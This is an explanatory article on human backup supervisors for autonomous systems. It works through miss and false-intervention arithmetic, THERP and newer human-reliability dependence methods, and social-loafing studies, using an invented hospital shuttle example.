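# Backup supervisors and overlapping operator duties in human-supervised autonomous systems

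## What a backup supervisor does, and how duties come to overlap

A backup supervisor catches what another person misses or cannot get to while both oversee a machine that mostly runs itself. The machine, called an *asset* here, may be a self-driving vehicle, a warehouse robot, a drone or an automated process in a chemical plant. An asset's primary supervisor is the person first responsible for noticing and correcting its failures. Aviation, shipping, medicine and the nuclear industry have long used a second person in this way, and companies that run autonomous vehicles now do the same.

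Suppose a driverless shuttle carries staff around a hospital campus. Ruth supervises it from a control room, where she has its camera views and a button that stops it. Owen, her backup, sits at the next desk. He could be there for four reasons. The first is to cover for Ruth if she leaves her desk, falls ill or loses her connection. The second is to notice what she misses, such as the shuttle edging towards a parked ambulance. The third is to correct her decisions, for example if she sees the ambulance but wrongly tells the shuttle to pass. The fourth is to share the work when there is too much for one person, as when the shuttle stalls just as a passenger calls on the intercom.

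A miss is a failure that needs human action and does not get it in time. Owen is there to reduce misses. But he also has a stop button, and if he halts a shuttle that was behaving correctly, he has made a false intervention, which causes a delay and can throw a standing passenger to the floor. A fair account of what he adds has to count both the misses he prevents and the false interventions he makes.

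### Where the idea comes from

Backup supervisors are modelled on backup hardware. Engineers fit a second pump or a second flight computer so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) recounts that many safety analysts have urged high-risk organisations to build in redundancy throughout. When the backup is a person, this is called human redundancy. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives two reasons to expect it to help: different people may bring different skills, and the task gets more time overall.

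Clarke set out a theoretical framework for human redundancy in 2005, which later writers cite for the ways in which people differ from spare parts. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, a dissertation on how inspectors search components for flaws, reports Clarke's point that a checker may fail to perceive a colleague's error because he believes the colleague is competent, an effect that doesn't occur between mechanical backups such as pumps. Swain and Guttmann had already noted in 1983 that it matters whether the checker knows the first inspector and how good he thinks the inspector is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, contrast the engineering view that safety rises directly with the number of backups with the fact that a person's motivation and performance depend on how reliable that person thinks the rest of the system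 is. Human failures are therefore not independent of one another, and engineering calculations of redundancy can't be applied to people unchanged.

A further difference is what the second person believes about the situation. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) studies the two-pilot crews of Apache attack helicopters. It starts from a definition of social redundancy as the presence of people able to take over all or part of a task from others, then argues that this ability may not be enough. If the pilot who takes over has the same presumptions as the pilot who misread the scene, the swap changes nothing. Shared training and a shared cockpit make it easy for two pilots to work together but harder for either to bring a fresh view.

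### Watching together, checking afterwards, waiting for a call

Owen can back Ruth up in three ways, and each suits different jobs.

In parallel monitoring, Ruth and Owen watch the shuttle at the same time. Cymek gives the example of aircraft and large ships, where two or more people monitor the autopilot and step in if it fails. This arrangement is well suited to catching what the first person missed. It also works well when Ruth is briefly absent, because Owen already knows where the shuttle is and what it has been doing. He can correct a wrong decision if he sees Ruth make it and has time to object. At a busy moment he can take over the intercom, but then only Ruth is watching the shuttle until the call ends.

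In a sequential check, a second person reviews the work after the first has done it. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram one after the other, or a second nurse recalculates a drug dose. The second person may see the first one's answer (a nonblinded check) or not (a blinded check). A sequential check is good at correcting decisions, and it can also find things the first person overlooked if the evidence is still available, as an X-ray image is. The scene around a moving shuttle keeps changing, so Owen can check in sequence only an instruction that the shuttle waits for before it moves. A sequential check does not help when Ruth is absent, because there is no decision to review, and at a peak it adds work.

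As a standby backup, Owen does something else until somebody calls him or Ruth becomes unavailable. He can cover an absence and take on some of the work at peak times. He cannot notice what Ruth missed, because he isn't looking, and he will correct her decision only if she doubts it enough to ask. In aviation, current cockpits are certified for one pilot to fly if the other can no longer do the job, and the remaining pilot has been in the cockpit all along. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) discusses airliners with a single pilot, where an operator on the ground would work with the automation to land the aircraft if the pilot became incapacitated. Like Owen, that operator would cover an absence without having followed the work beforehand.

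Workplaces often blur these types. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, collected the terms that high-hazard industries use for human checks. In the nuclear industry, a peer check happens at the same time and place as the action, to prevent an error, while independent verification happens later and at a distance, to find an error already made. Independent verification helps only if the error can still be corrected before it does damage. When Watson and Sides's consultancy reviewed the checks at a British nuclear licensee, it found that staff differed widely on what the key terms meant and that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Watson and Sides also looked for evidence that checks in the nuclear and energy sectors are as reliable as those sectors require, and found none.

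### The steps of one intervention

Suppose roadworkers have moved a line of cones overnight, and the shuttle follows the cones towards the oncoming lane. It travels at 5 metres a second and will cross the centre line in 40 metres. These numbers are invented but typical of a slow vehicle. Braking at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes a little over 6 metres, so somebody has to press the stop button within about 6.75 seconds. In that time one person has to be available, notice the cones, understand that the shuttle is following them into traffic, decide to stop it, and act, so Owen helps only if he completes all five steps himself.

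Availability is the easiest to overlook on a staffing plan, because Owen may be on shift and at his desk but busy with a call about something else.

A backup supervisor may miss a problem for the same reason the first supervisor did. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a case from medical physics in which a clinic adds a second physicist to check each treatment plan, but the whole clinic is too busy, and the second physicist misses the same critical item as the first.

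One problem is vigilance decline, the loss of accuracy that comes with time spent watching for rare signals. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it during the Second World War, when radar operators lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency after half an hour. In his laboratory test, a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, about one per second, and occasionally made a double jump. Participants watched it, typically for two hours, and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. Their accuracy fell markedly after about 30 minutes. The Air Force shortened its operators' time on watch as a result. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same problem in present-day autonomous systems. People who supervise a reliable system for long periods grow distracted and less sensitive to abnormal signals, while they still appear to be doing the job.

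The other is automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as occurring when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and a performance failure follows. The person may fail to act, go along with a system that is wrong, or respond too late. Experts and novices are both prone to it, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the article cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Cymek and colleagues follow the view that complacency is learned. With each uneventful hour, the supervisor learns that checking is not worth the effort and turns to other things.

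Vigilance decline and complacency need different remedies. If Owen relieves Ruth after half an hour, he arrives rested, which should help with vigilance decline. The change should help much less with complacency, because Owen, like Ruth, has watched the shuttle run without fault over the same six months.

A person can notice something and still misunderstand it. Watson and Sides say one cause of poor checks is a task design that passes information from the first person to the second beforehand, so that the second forms a false expectation and misses the error. If Ruth has just remarked that the cones look fine today, they will probably look fine to Owen too.

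When the checker then has to decide what to do, Watson and Sides report two problems. One is deference to authority, where he keeps quiet because the other person outranks him. The other is a belief that someone else will catch the error. That belief is close to what psychologists call social loafing, where people put less effort into a task they think they share.

The last step is to act in time, which is hardest for a backup on standby. If Ruth needs four seconds to realise she wants help, Owen has less than three for everything else. Satellite operators face a milder form of the problem. Most spacecraft switch to a spare unit automatically when a part fails, and ground staff must verify at once that the switch has worked. According to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), switching by hand can interrupt service because the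 operator may respond late. *Human-controllable AI* goes further, claiming that highly autonomous systems typically run faster than people can react, which makes real-time monitoring impossible. That is too sweeping for a slow shuttle with a working brake, but it may well be right for a faster machine, and a second person with the same reaction time would not change that.

### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

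The kind of remote work determines which of these steps a person performs, and the term "remote operator" covers at least three kinds. In remote monitoring, a person watches the vehicle and can raise an alarm or order a stop. In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a question ("may I cross this line to get round the lorry?") and the person answers or advises, while the vehicle still controls its own steering and braking. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

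A remote monitor has a chance of catching the shuttle's error with the moved cones, but a remote assistant has almost none, because the software has classed the cones as a valid lane and doesn't request help. Remote assistance covers only the situations that a vehicle detects it can't handle, so a person or another system has to cover the rest.

Each duty also needs a different kind of backup. For a remote monitor, the obvious backup is another person watching. A stationary vehicle that has asked for advice can usually wait a little, so a standby colleague can help if the first assistant is busy, and there may be time for a second person to check the first assistant's answer. Remote driving doesn't allow such delays. The driver acts continuously and cannot drive two vehicles at once, and a backup has to grasp speed, position and traffic in the moment of taking the controls. The duties conflict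 when one person does all three in the same shift, because driving one vehicle stops that person from watching the others.

### Who holds which duty

A simple table shows this sort of conflict before it happens. It lists the people down the side and the assets or duties across the top, and marks who is responsible for what. Suppose the hospital now runs two shuttles, and a third person, Farid, answers the passengers' calls. At first each person has one duty. Management then asks for a backup for every duty without hiring anyone.

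| | Shuttle 1 | Shuttle 2 | Passenger calls | Duties held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | primary | backup | | 2 |
| Owen | | primary | backup | 2 |
| Farid | backup | | primary | 2 |
| **People per duty** | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

In this table, "overlapping duties" can mean redundancy, where two people hold the same duty (two marks in a column), or combined work, where one person holds two duties (two marks in a row). Redundancy protects against one person's failure, while combined work creates the risk that both duties will need the same person at once.

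With a fixed staff, assigning more people to each duty also gives each person more duties. Each assignment pairs one person with one duty, so the average number of duties per person equals the number of duties times the people per duty, divided by the number of people. If three staff cover three duties with one person on each, they average one duty apiece. With two people on each duty, they average two. The hospital would need six people to put two on every duty and still leave everyone with a single duty.

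The marks in the table don't all represent the same amount of work. A standby duty takes little effort until the call comes, whereas watching in parallel takes effort all day. The average can also hide an uneven split, since a manager could make Ruth the backup for everything. Timing is a worse problem. If heavy rain stops both shuttles at once, Ruth and Owen are each busy with their own shuttle and passengers in both are calling Farid, so none of the three backups in the table is available when needed.

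The same table can hold an older distinction between two forms of redundancy, which Bakx quotes from *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of flight operations on aircraft carriers. In functional duplication, two units perform the same function. In functional overlap, they have only some functional areas in common. Two people whose only duty is to watch Shuttle 1 are duplicates, while Ruth and Owen overlap because each also has a duty the other does not.

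One operator can accumulate many duties even when the system has only one type of asset. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that sent a group of robots to explore underground spaces under one human supervisor. At the first field deployment, in tunnels, the supervisor found that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. The team let the supervisor correct reports before passing them on. The supervisor could also send a robot to inspect a promising area. Each extra task was sensible, but they all fell to the same person. As the fleet grew, the workload rose substantially, and the team had to improve its displays and procedures to reduce it.

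Cymek and colleagues built a laboratory task with both kinds of overlap, modelled on a chemical plant's control room. Every participant had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and monitor an automated process. An order stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and a coolant exchange took at least 14 to 38 seconds. A monitoring case disappeared after five seconds unless the participant began to check it, so participants had to divide the same few seconds among their duties. The researchers told half the participants that they worked alone. They told the others that a partner shared the monitoring, but that each person remained responsible for their own ordering and coolant exchanges. The partner added a second person to the monitoring without reducing the number of duties anyone had.

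In working organisations, the rows can fill without anyone deciding to combine jobs. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument Bakx summarises, pointed out that redundancy adds capacity, which organisations sometimes use for production instead of holding for emergencies. A backup who has nothing to do most days looks like spare labour, so Owen gets a shuttle of his own to watch, and later perhaps another, while the staffing plan still lists him as Ruth's backup.

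## Calculating what a second supervisor adds

The hospital can work out how much Owen adds as a backup before it gives him a shuttle of his own. Suppose Ruth and Owen, each watching alone, miss 10% of the events that need somebody to act. (All the figures for the shuttle here are invented.) Out of 1,000 such events, Ruth misses 100. If Owen is no more likely to miss those 100 than any others, he catches 90 of them, so together they miss 10, or 1%.

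Engineers do the same sum for pumps that run in parallel. For any number of supervisors:

chance that everyone misses = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is one person's chance of missing the event. A third person who misses 10% of events would bring the joint figure down to 0.1%, and a fourth to 0.01%. The formula assumes the failures are independent, meaning that one person's miss doesn't change the chance that the next person will miss too.

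The calculation also needs Owen's true miss rate, including events he misses while doing other things. If he is free to watch for 80% of the shift and catches 90% of events while watching, he catches 72% overall and misses 28%. The pair then misses 2.8% of events, nearly three times the figure on the staffing plan. Swain and Guttmann's draft manual for estimating human error, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), already treated the share of time that operators are free to scan their panels separately from the dependence between operators. Even 2.8% is too low if Owen tends to be busy when Ruth is struggling, as he would be in heavy rain.

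### The price of a second stop button

A second stop button also means more false interventions. Suppose Owen and Ruth each intervene in 2% of the situations that need no stop. The pair's performance then depends on who has to agree before the shuttle stops.

Suppose each supervisor independently misses 10% of events and intervenes falsely 2% of the time. If either can stop the system, an event gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rate falls to 1%. False interventions rise to 3.96%, because the chance that neither supervisor makes one is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. If both must agree, they miss 19% of events, because the chance that both catch an event is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. False interventions fall to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, because both supervisors must make the same mistake.

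| Rule | Misses | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either may stop | 1% | 3.96% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |

Requiring both supervisors to agree nearly doubles the misses. If a manager adds Owen for safety but tells him to check with Ruth before he presses anything, the shuttle is less safe than it was with Ruth alone.

The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable. Misses are a share of the rare events that need a stop, while false interventions are a share of everything else that might prompt one. If the shuttle meets 10 real hazards in a month and 1,000 situations that only look awkward, Ruth alone would miss one hazard and make 20 false stops. With Owen and the "either" rule, they would miss 0.1 hazards on average and make 39.6 false stops. Adding Owen prevents 0.9 misses but causes 19.6 extra stops, or about 22 for each miss prevented.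 That is a good trade if a miss means a collision and a stop means a short delay, but a poor one if sudden stops often hurt passengers.

### Why two people miss the same events

Even if Ruth and Owen work in separate buildings and cannot talk to each other, they will both miss the same events more often than the formula predicts, because some events are hard for everyone.

Suppose 90% of events are easy and each supervisor misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, and each supervisor misses 55% of them. Each person's overall miss rate is still 10% (4.5% from the easy events and 5.5% from the hard ones). But the pair now misses 0.05 × 0.05 of the easy events and 0.55 × 0.55 of the hard ones. Weighted by frequency, that is 3.25% of all events, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. The pair's miss rate is higher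 even though neither supervisor influences the other, and measuring Ruth and Owen separately would not reveal this.

People who work together can also fail together because, for example, they share the same view of the situation or a remark has shaped what both expect. Analysts call the combined effect dependence, the degree to which one person's failure makes another's failure on the same event more likely.

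### Five levels of dependence

The standard method for quantifying dependence comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which analysts developed for nuclear power in the 1970s. Swain and Guttmann's final handbook (1983) has five equations, one for each level of dependence from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the field still relies on these equations more than four decades later.

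Each equation uses k, Owen's chance of missing an event if his misses are independent of Ruth's, to calculate his chance of missing an event that Ruth has missed. Multiplying the result by Ruth's miss rate gives the chance that both miss the event.

| Level of dependence | Owen's chance of missing what Ruth missed | Joint misses, 10% each | Joint misses, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 0.01% |
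| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 1.45% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 2.29% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 1% |

If Ruth and Owen each miss 10% of events and their misses are moderately dependent, Owen's chance of missing an event that Ruth missed is (1 + 0.6) / 7, or about 22.9%. Both therefore miss 10% × 22.9%, or about 2.29%, of events.

All five equations are versions of a single one, as Yang and Park show:

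chance that Owen misses what Ruth missed = d + (1 − d) × k

Here d is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. It can be read as the share of Ruth's misses whose cause is certain to make Owen miss too. On the rest, he has his usual chance of missing. If the two have the same overall miss rate, d is also the statistical correlation between their misses. In the example with easy and hard events, d is 0.25, between moderate and high.

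Dependence multiplies joint misses by a larger factor as supervisors get better at the job. If each misses 10% of problems, low dependence raises joint misses from 1% to 1.45%, which a manager could reasonably ignore. If each misses 1%, low dependence raises joint misses sixfold, from 0.01% to about 0.06%, and high dependence raises them fiftyfold. Owen cannot catch the share d of Ruth's misses that defeats them both, however good he becomes, so he can cut her misses by at most a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate and 2 at high. An organisation with well-trained staff should probably spend its next pound on making their errors less dependent.

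Dependence also changes the rate of false interventions. Whatever the dependence, the false intervention rates under the "either" and "both" rules add up to the sum of the two people's individual rates. If high dependence applies to correct and false interventions alike, the "either" rule gives 5.5% misses and 2.98% false interventions, compared with 1% and 3.96% under independence. Owen catches fewer of Ruth's misses but also adds fewer false interventions. At complete dependence, he presses the button only when Ruth does, so he has no effect.

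These equations can give an impossible result when the two people have different miss rates. Suppose Ruth misses 10% of events and Owen misses only 1% overall. If an analyst puts Ruth first and assumes high dependence, the calculated chance that both miss an event is 10% × 50.5%, or 5.05%. That is impossible, because the pair cannot both miss more events than Owen misses. Putting Owen first gives 1% × 55%, or 0.55%, which is at least possible. THERP deals with actions in sequence, so the order is already set. When two people watch in parallel, the analyst has to choose an order and should start with the person who misses less.

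### Choosing a level

The equations are simple to use once somebody has chosen the level, but that choice changes the answer by up to a factor of ten in the 10% case. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Kelly and Boring, 2009), includes a worksheet for choosing the level by rule. The worksheet comes from SPAR-H, a simpler method that uses the same equations. The analyst answers up to four questions about two successive tasks: whether the crew is the same, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear in between.

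| Crew | Time | Place and cues | Level | Joint misses, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same place | Complete | 10% |
| Same | Close | Different place | High | 5.5% |
| Same | Apart | Same place, no new cues | High | 5.5% |
| Same | Apart | Same place, new cues | Moderate | 2.29% |
| Same | Apart | Different place, no new cues | Moderate | 2.29% |
| Same | Apart | Different place, new cues | Low | 1.45% |
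| Different | Close | Any | Moderate | 2.29% |
| Different | Apart | Any | Low | 1.45% |

Ruth and Owen are in the same crew, sit side by side, and watch the same shuttle at the same moment. On a literal reading of the worksheet, they are completely dependent, so Owen adds nothing. Moving him to another room would lower the joint miss rate to 5.5%, and replacing him with somebody from a different crew would lower it to 2.29%.

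That reading is probably too harsh, because the worksheet is for successive tasks in a nuclear plant, not for two people at neighbouring desks. An exercise in the same course assumes only moderate dependence between a control-room supervisor who reads out a procedure and the operator who carries it out, even though they work on the same job. The hospital would estimate that Owen cuts Ruth's misses by more than three quarters if it follows the exercise, but not at all if it follows the worksheet.

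When using the worksheet for checkers, the analyst must assume at least moderate dependence if an error would be the third in a row, as when a second checker fails after the first, and at least high dependence if it would be the fourth. Suppose four people each miss 10% and the first checker has low dependence on the original worker. With the minimum dependence allowed for the later checkers, two people together miss 1.45%, three miss 0.33% and four miss 0.18%. If their failures were independent, the figures would be 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The fourth person cuts the remaining misses by less than half, and an organisation that expected each added person to cut them by a factor of ten would underestimate the final rate by a factor of 18.

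### The evidence behind the numbers

Yang and Park point out that the levels' values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but people went on using them unchanged for forty years.

Yang and Park set out to estimate d from data. They used records of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. (Professional operators also took part in the wider programme, but they made too few errors on so simple a simulator to be useful.) For each pair of actions, the researchers counted how many students failed the earlier action, and how many of those also failed the later one. They then solved the general equation for d:

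d = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

In this equation, w is the number of trials in which the earlier action failed, and m is the number in which both actions failed. The researchers set k to 0.1%, the standard SPAR-H value for an action. They could not get k from the experiment because they assumed that earlier actions had already affected every later one.

Their eight example pairs gave values of d from about 20% to 100%, all above the 14.3% that THERP uses for moderate dependence. These estimates shouldn't be taken at face value. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials. The lowest estimate comes from five students who failed the earlier action, one of whom also failed the later one, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed both. All eight pairs also include at least one double failure, whereas a pair with none would have given a value of zero.

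The estimates of d also depend on the assumed value of k. Students failed the earlier actions in 6% to 33% of trials, so an unaided error rate of 0.1% for the later actions seems low. If the true rate were 10%, the lowest estimate of d would fall from about 20% to about 11%.

Each trial had only one student, which is the larger problem for anyone staffing a control room. A student who has misunderstood the procedure may well fail two steps in a row, but one person's successive errors don't show whether a second person would have caught them. To get an estimate for Ruth and Owen, the hospital would have to collect its own record of what both of them did on the same events. Yang and Park's analysis, which they call preliminary, shows that d can be estimated in principle, but it gives no reason to prefer 1/7 to any other number for two supervisors.

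### Giving the shared cause its own probability

Another approach is to identify a cause that could make both people fail and estimate how often it occurs. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, completed a method of this kind in 2025, which Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*. Older methods start with every combination of human failures that could lead to an accident, which can number in the tens of thousands, and treat the failures in each one as fully dependent unless the analyst can justify otherwise. In the new method, analysts look for a believable cause that would make a whole group of actions fail, write a short account of how it would happen, and add the cause to the risk model as a separate event.

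The arithmetic is easy to try on the shuttle. Suppose that in 0.5% of events the control room's video lags by several seconds, so that everyone watching is too late. In the rest, Ruth and Owen each miss 10% independently:

joint misses = 0.5% + 99.5% × 10% × 10% ≈ 1.5%

Adding a third person brings this down to 0.6%, and a fourth to 0.51%. Adding more people cannot bring it below 0.5%, because they all watch the same delayed video. Fixing the delay would bring the original pair's figure down to 1%.

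Under THERP's equations for low dependence, joint misses fall from 1.45% to 0.06% as each person's miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, because the equations treat the shared part as a fraction of Ruth's misses. But video lag doesn't shrink as Ruth improves. With the lag modeled as a separate event, the same improvement lowers joint misses only to 0.51%. THERP's equations can therefore make training look far more useful than it is when the shared cause lies in the equipment.

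Thornsbury and colleagues analyse a real type of problem, which is how to keep the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps intact when their cooling fails. They find seven operator actions that could help, such as stopping the pumps or starting another cooling pump. The chance that operators fail to recognise the need for an action ranges from 0.014% to 2.7%, depending on the action. An analyst who multiplied all seven probabilities would get about 3 in a billion billion.

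They next ask what could make a crew fail at all seven actions. Poor instruments don't seem a credible cause, because the plant has several separate alarms. Neither does a skipped line in a procedure, because no single step is common to all the actions. The remaining possibility is that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem, as happened during a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant, when the crew ignored the cooling of the pump seals. The method's recommended probability for this failure is 0.05% where less than an hour is available to recover, and they use it for the whole group. A quicker version of the method, which takes the lowest probability among the seven actions, gives 0.014%. The two results differ by a factor of about 3.6, much less than either differs from the multiplied figure.

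When more than an hour is available, the recommended value drops to 0.005%, because an emergency team or extra crew will have had time to arrive and analysts generally assume that such people fail to correct the problem only one time in ten. This 0.1 credit resembles the first calculation for Owen, which used a 10% miss rate and no dependence. It is plausible for newcomers who did not take part in the original misreading. It does not apply to the moved cones, where somebody must act within 6.75 seconds. It might suit a stationary shuttle that can wait for help, but the figure comes from nuclear practice, so the hospital should check it before using it.

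The method also sets a minimum probability that several people or actions all fail together. Analysts add it as a separate event to represent causes they have not thought of. The nuclear industry's standard for risk models requires such a minimum, and analysts have to set its value for each analysis. The minimum seems to have begun as a prompt to look again for a missed link whenever a joint probability came out very low, though many analysts came to treat it as a fixed limit. It is more useful as a prompt. If a plan with four supervisors has a predicted miss rate of one in 10,000 events, the sensible response is to ask what could stop all four at once.

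EPRI's method still relies on judgement, but applies it more usefully. The developers first set the 0.005% value at 0.001%, then raised it because they were so unsure of it, and they made the short-term value simply ten times larger. A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws, but asked for better documentation of how analysts decide which actions share a cause. This matters because a cause that nobody identifies gets no probability apart from the floor. The method is useful for staffing because engineers can check a claim such as "the video lags in 0.5% of events" against a log and then act on it, which they can't do with a rating of "moderate dependence".

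### Building up dependence from its parts

NRC staff took a middle course in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021). They still adjust the second person's error probability, but require the analyst to say what causes the adjustment. The analyst first looks for five possible links between two failures: the same functions or systems, the same location, the same personnel, the same procedures, or closeness in time. If there are none, the analyst leaves the probability unchanged. If the first failure makes the second certain, the probability becomes 1. For anything in between, the analyst does a quick screening calculation or a detailed one.

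The guidance distinguishes three ways in which one failure can lead to another, and all three could occur in Owen's control room. In consequential dependency, the first failure changes the situation. For example, Ruth tells the shuttle to pass the ambulance, which leaves Owen two seconds to object instead of six. In cognitive dependency, both people have the same information or the same idea of what is happening. In resource-sharing dependency, two jobs need something there isn't enough of, often a person, which is why the hospital's duty table fails in heavy rain.

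In the screening calculation, each link that applies gets a probability of its own, and the analyst combines these with the second person's ordinary error rate. Suppose Owen ordinarily misses 10%. Sharing a camera with Ruth adds a 5% chance of failure, and hearing her say that the cones look fine adds another 10%. He catches the problem only if he escapes all three:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 23%

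Ruth also misses 10%, so the pair misses 2.3%. This is almost exactly THERP's figure for moderate dependence, because with a single link the two calculations are algebraically the same. A 5% link on its own reproduces low dependence. The hospital can now also see how much each link adds to joint misses. If Ruth keeps her opinion of the cones to herself, Owen's chance of missing what she missed falls from 23% to 14.5%, and joint misses fall from 2.3% to 1.45%.

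Analysts using IDHEAS-DEP can raise the estimated probability of a second failure after a first failure, but they do not lower it after a first success. The NRC issued the method's guidance in November 2021 as a research information letter. Such letters are not regulatory guidance, though the agency's regulatory offices may take them into account. An operator who cites IDHEAS-DEP is therefore citing a research method and cannot present the result as required or approved by the NRC.

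### Shared causes and their remedies

An organisation can use these methods without deciding which is right. To do so, it lists what could make both supervisors fail on the same event, estimates how often each cause occurs, and removes the most frequent ones it can.

| Shared cause | Why both people miss the event | What removes or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Same display | A blind spot or a delay hides the event from both | A second view from a different camera or sensor, through separate software |
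| Same training | Both look for the same signs and have the same gaps | A backup with different experience, or drills on failures that the usual course leaves out |
| Same briefing | Both expect the scene to be harmless | Separate briefings, and a rule that the backup judges the scene before hearing the other's view |
| Same network | One fault cuts off both people | A second connection by a separate route, and a vehicle that stops itself when it loses contact |
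| Same fatigue | Both are near the end of the same long shift | Staggered shifts, so that one of the pair is always fairly fresh |
| Same distraction | Both turn to the louder problem | A standing rule about who keeps watching the vehicle |

The evidence for individual remedies is thin. In Yang and Park's data, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions were in different areas of the operator's screen. This fits the advice to give Owen a different view, but it has the same weaknesses as their other results, and again each student worked alone. Unexpectedly, dependence was higher when the two actions required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs were often successive parts of one job, such as diagnosing a fault and then acting on it. If so, giving Ruth the diagnosis and Owen the action would not make him an independent check on her, because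 he would act on any mistake she made.

Thornsbury and colleagues list a change of crew or shift as one thing that helps make failures independent. Staggering the shifts gives part of that benefit, but Ruth and Owen can end up sharing a briefing again if she tells him what to expect at handover. None of these measures deals with a separate loss, which is that Owen can make less effort when he knows Ruth is watching too.

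The network is the easiest cause of joint failure to check and the most harmful to overlook. If Ruth and Owen both depend on one mobile carrier, and its signal drops out on the far side of the campus, neither can see the shuttle there or stop it. A contract with a second carrier helps only if the two carriers use different masts.

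## Checking whether people slacken when someone else is also watching

Social loafing occurs when Owen eases off because Ruth is watching too. It differs from dependence because it can raise each person's miss rate without making them miss the same events. If the hospital measures Owen's miss rate while he works alone and uses it in the formulas for a pair, it will overestimate what he adds.

Two supervisors can each slacken somewhat and still miss fewer events together than one would alone. Ruth alone misses 10% of events. If she and Owen miss events independently, each person's miss rate can rise to 31.6% (the square root of 10%) before the pair does no better than Ruth alone. Each would then catch 68.4% of events instead of 90%, a loss of about a quarter. Supervisors who miss only 1% of events alone have less room to slacken. A pair of them does no better than one alone once each misses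 10%, which happens when each catches only 9% fewer events.

Cymek and colleagues base their explanation of loafing on the psychologists Karau and Williams's 1993 argument that people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to bring about a result they value. One diligent person can usually check an automated system completely, so a second may conclude that his checks add little. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of people working with a robot, lists conditions that make loafing worse: nobody can evaluate each person's part, the task seems unimportant, the colleague is good at it, or the two contributions duplicate each other. Owen and a competent colleague watch the same shuttle, and on an uneventful day nobody can tell how well Owen watched it.

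Having someone else present can also make people work harder. People often do simple, practised tasks better in front of others, and some try to outdo a colleague when everyone can see who did what. We therefore can't predict from theory alone what Owen will do.

### Crews against individuals

Nearly all the early research on errors with automated aids tested one person at a time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with individuals in an experiment published in 2000. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed a point on a map or when a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map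 and gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If one person misses 1.85 events out of six, two people watching independently should miss only about 0.6, a large improvement that did not appear in the results. Participants who were warned beforehand about these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 on average, against 3.84 after the usual training) but did not miss fewer events.

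Loafing may explain why the second person helped so little. Skitka cites earlier work in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But the crew experiment did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, and the second person had other reasons to contribute little. He had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and he had to tell his partner about any event he noticed because only the partner could press the buttons.

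In a parallel simulation at a NASA centre, crews of two pilots made the same kinds of error. No pilots worked alone, so the simulation can't show whether the second pilot helped. It was probably the experiment that Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published in 2001, which Cymek and colleagues cite as another study that found no obvious benefit from a team.

### Counting the checks

To find out whether people slacken, researchers had to record what each person did. Domeinski and colleagues in 2007, and Manzey and colleagues in 2013, gave people several tasks at once, including checking an automated process. Some participants believed they were working alone, while others believed a crewmate was checking the same process. Cymek and colleagues report that in both experiments, people who believed they had a crewmate checked significantly less and ran a higher risk of missing a failure. Neither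 team compared a pair's combined checks with one person's. People working alone had checked almost everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

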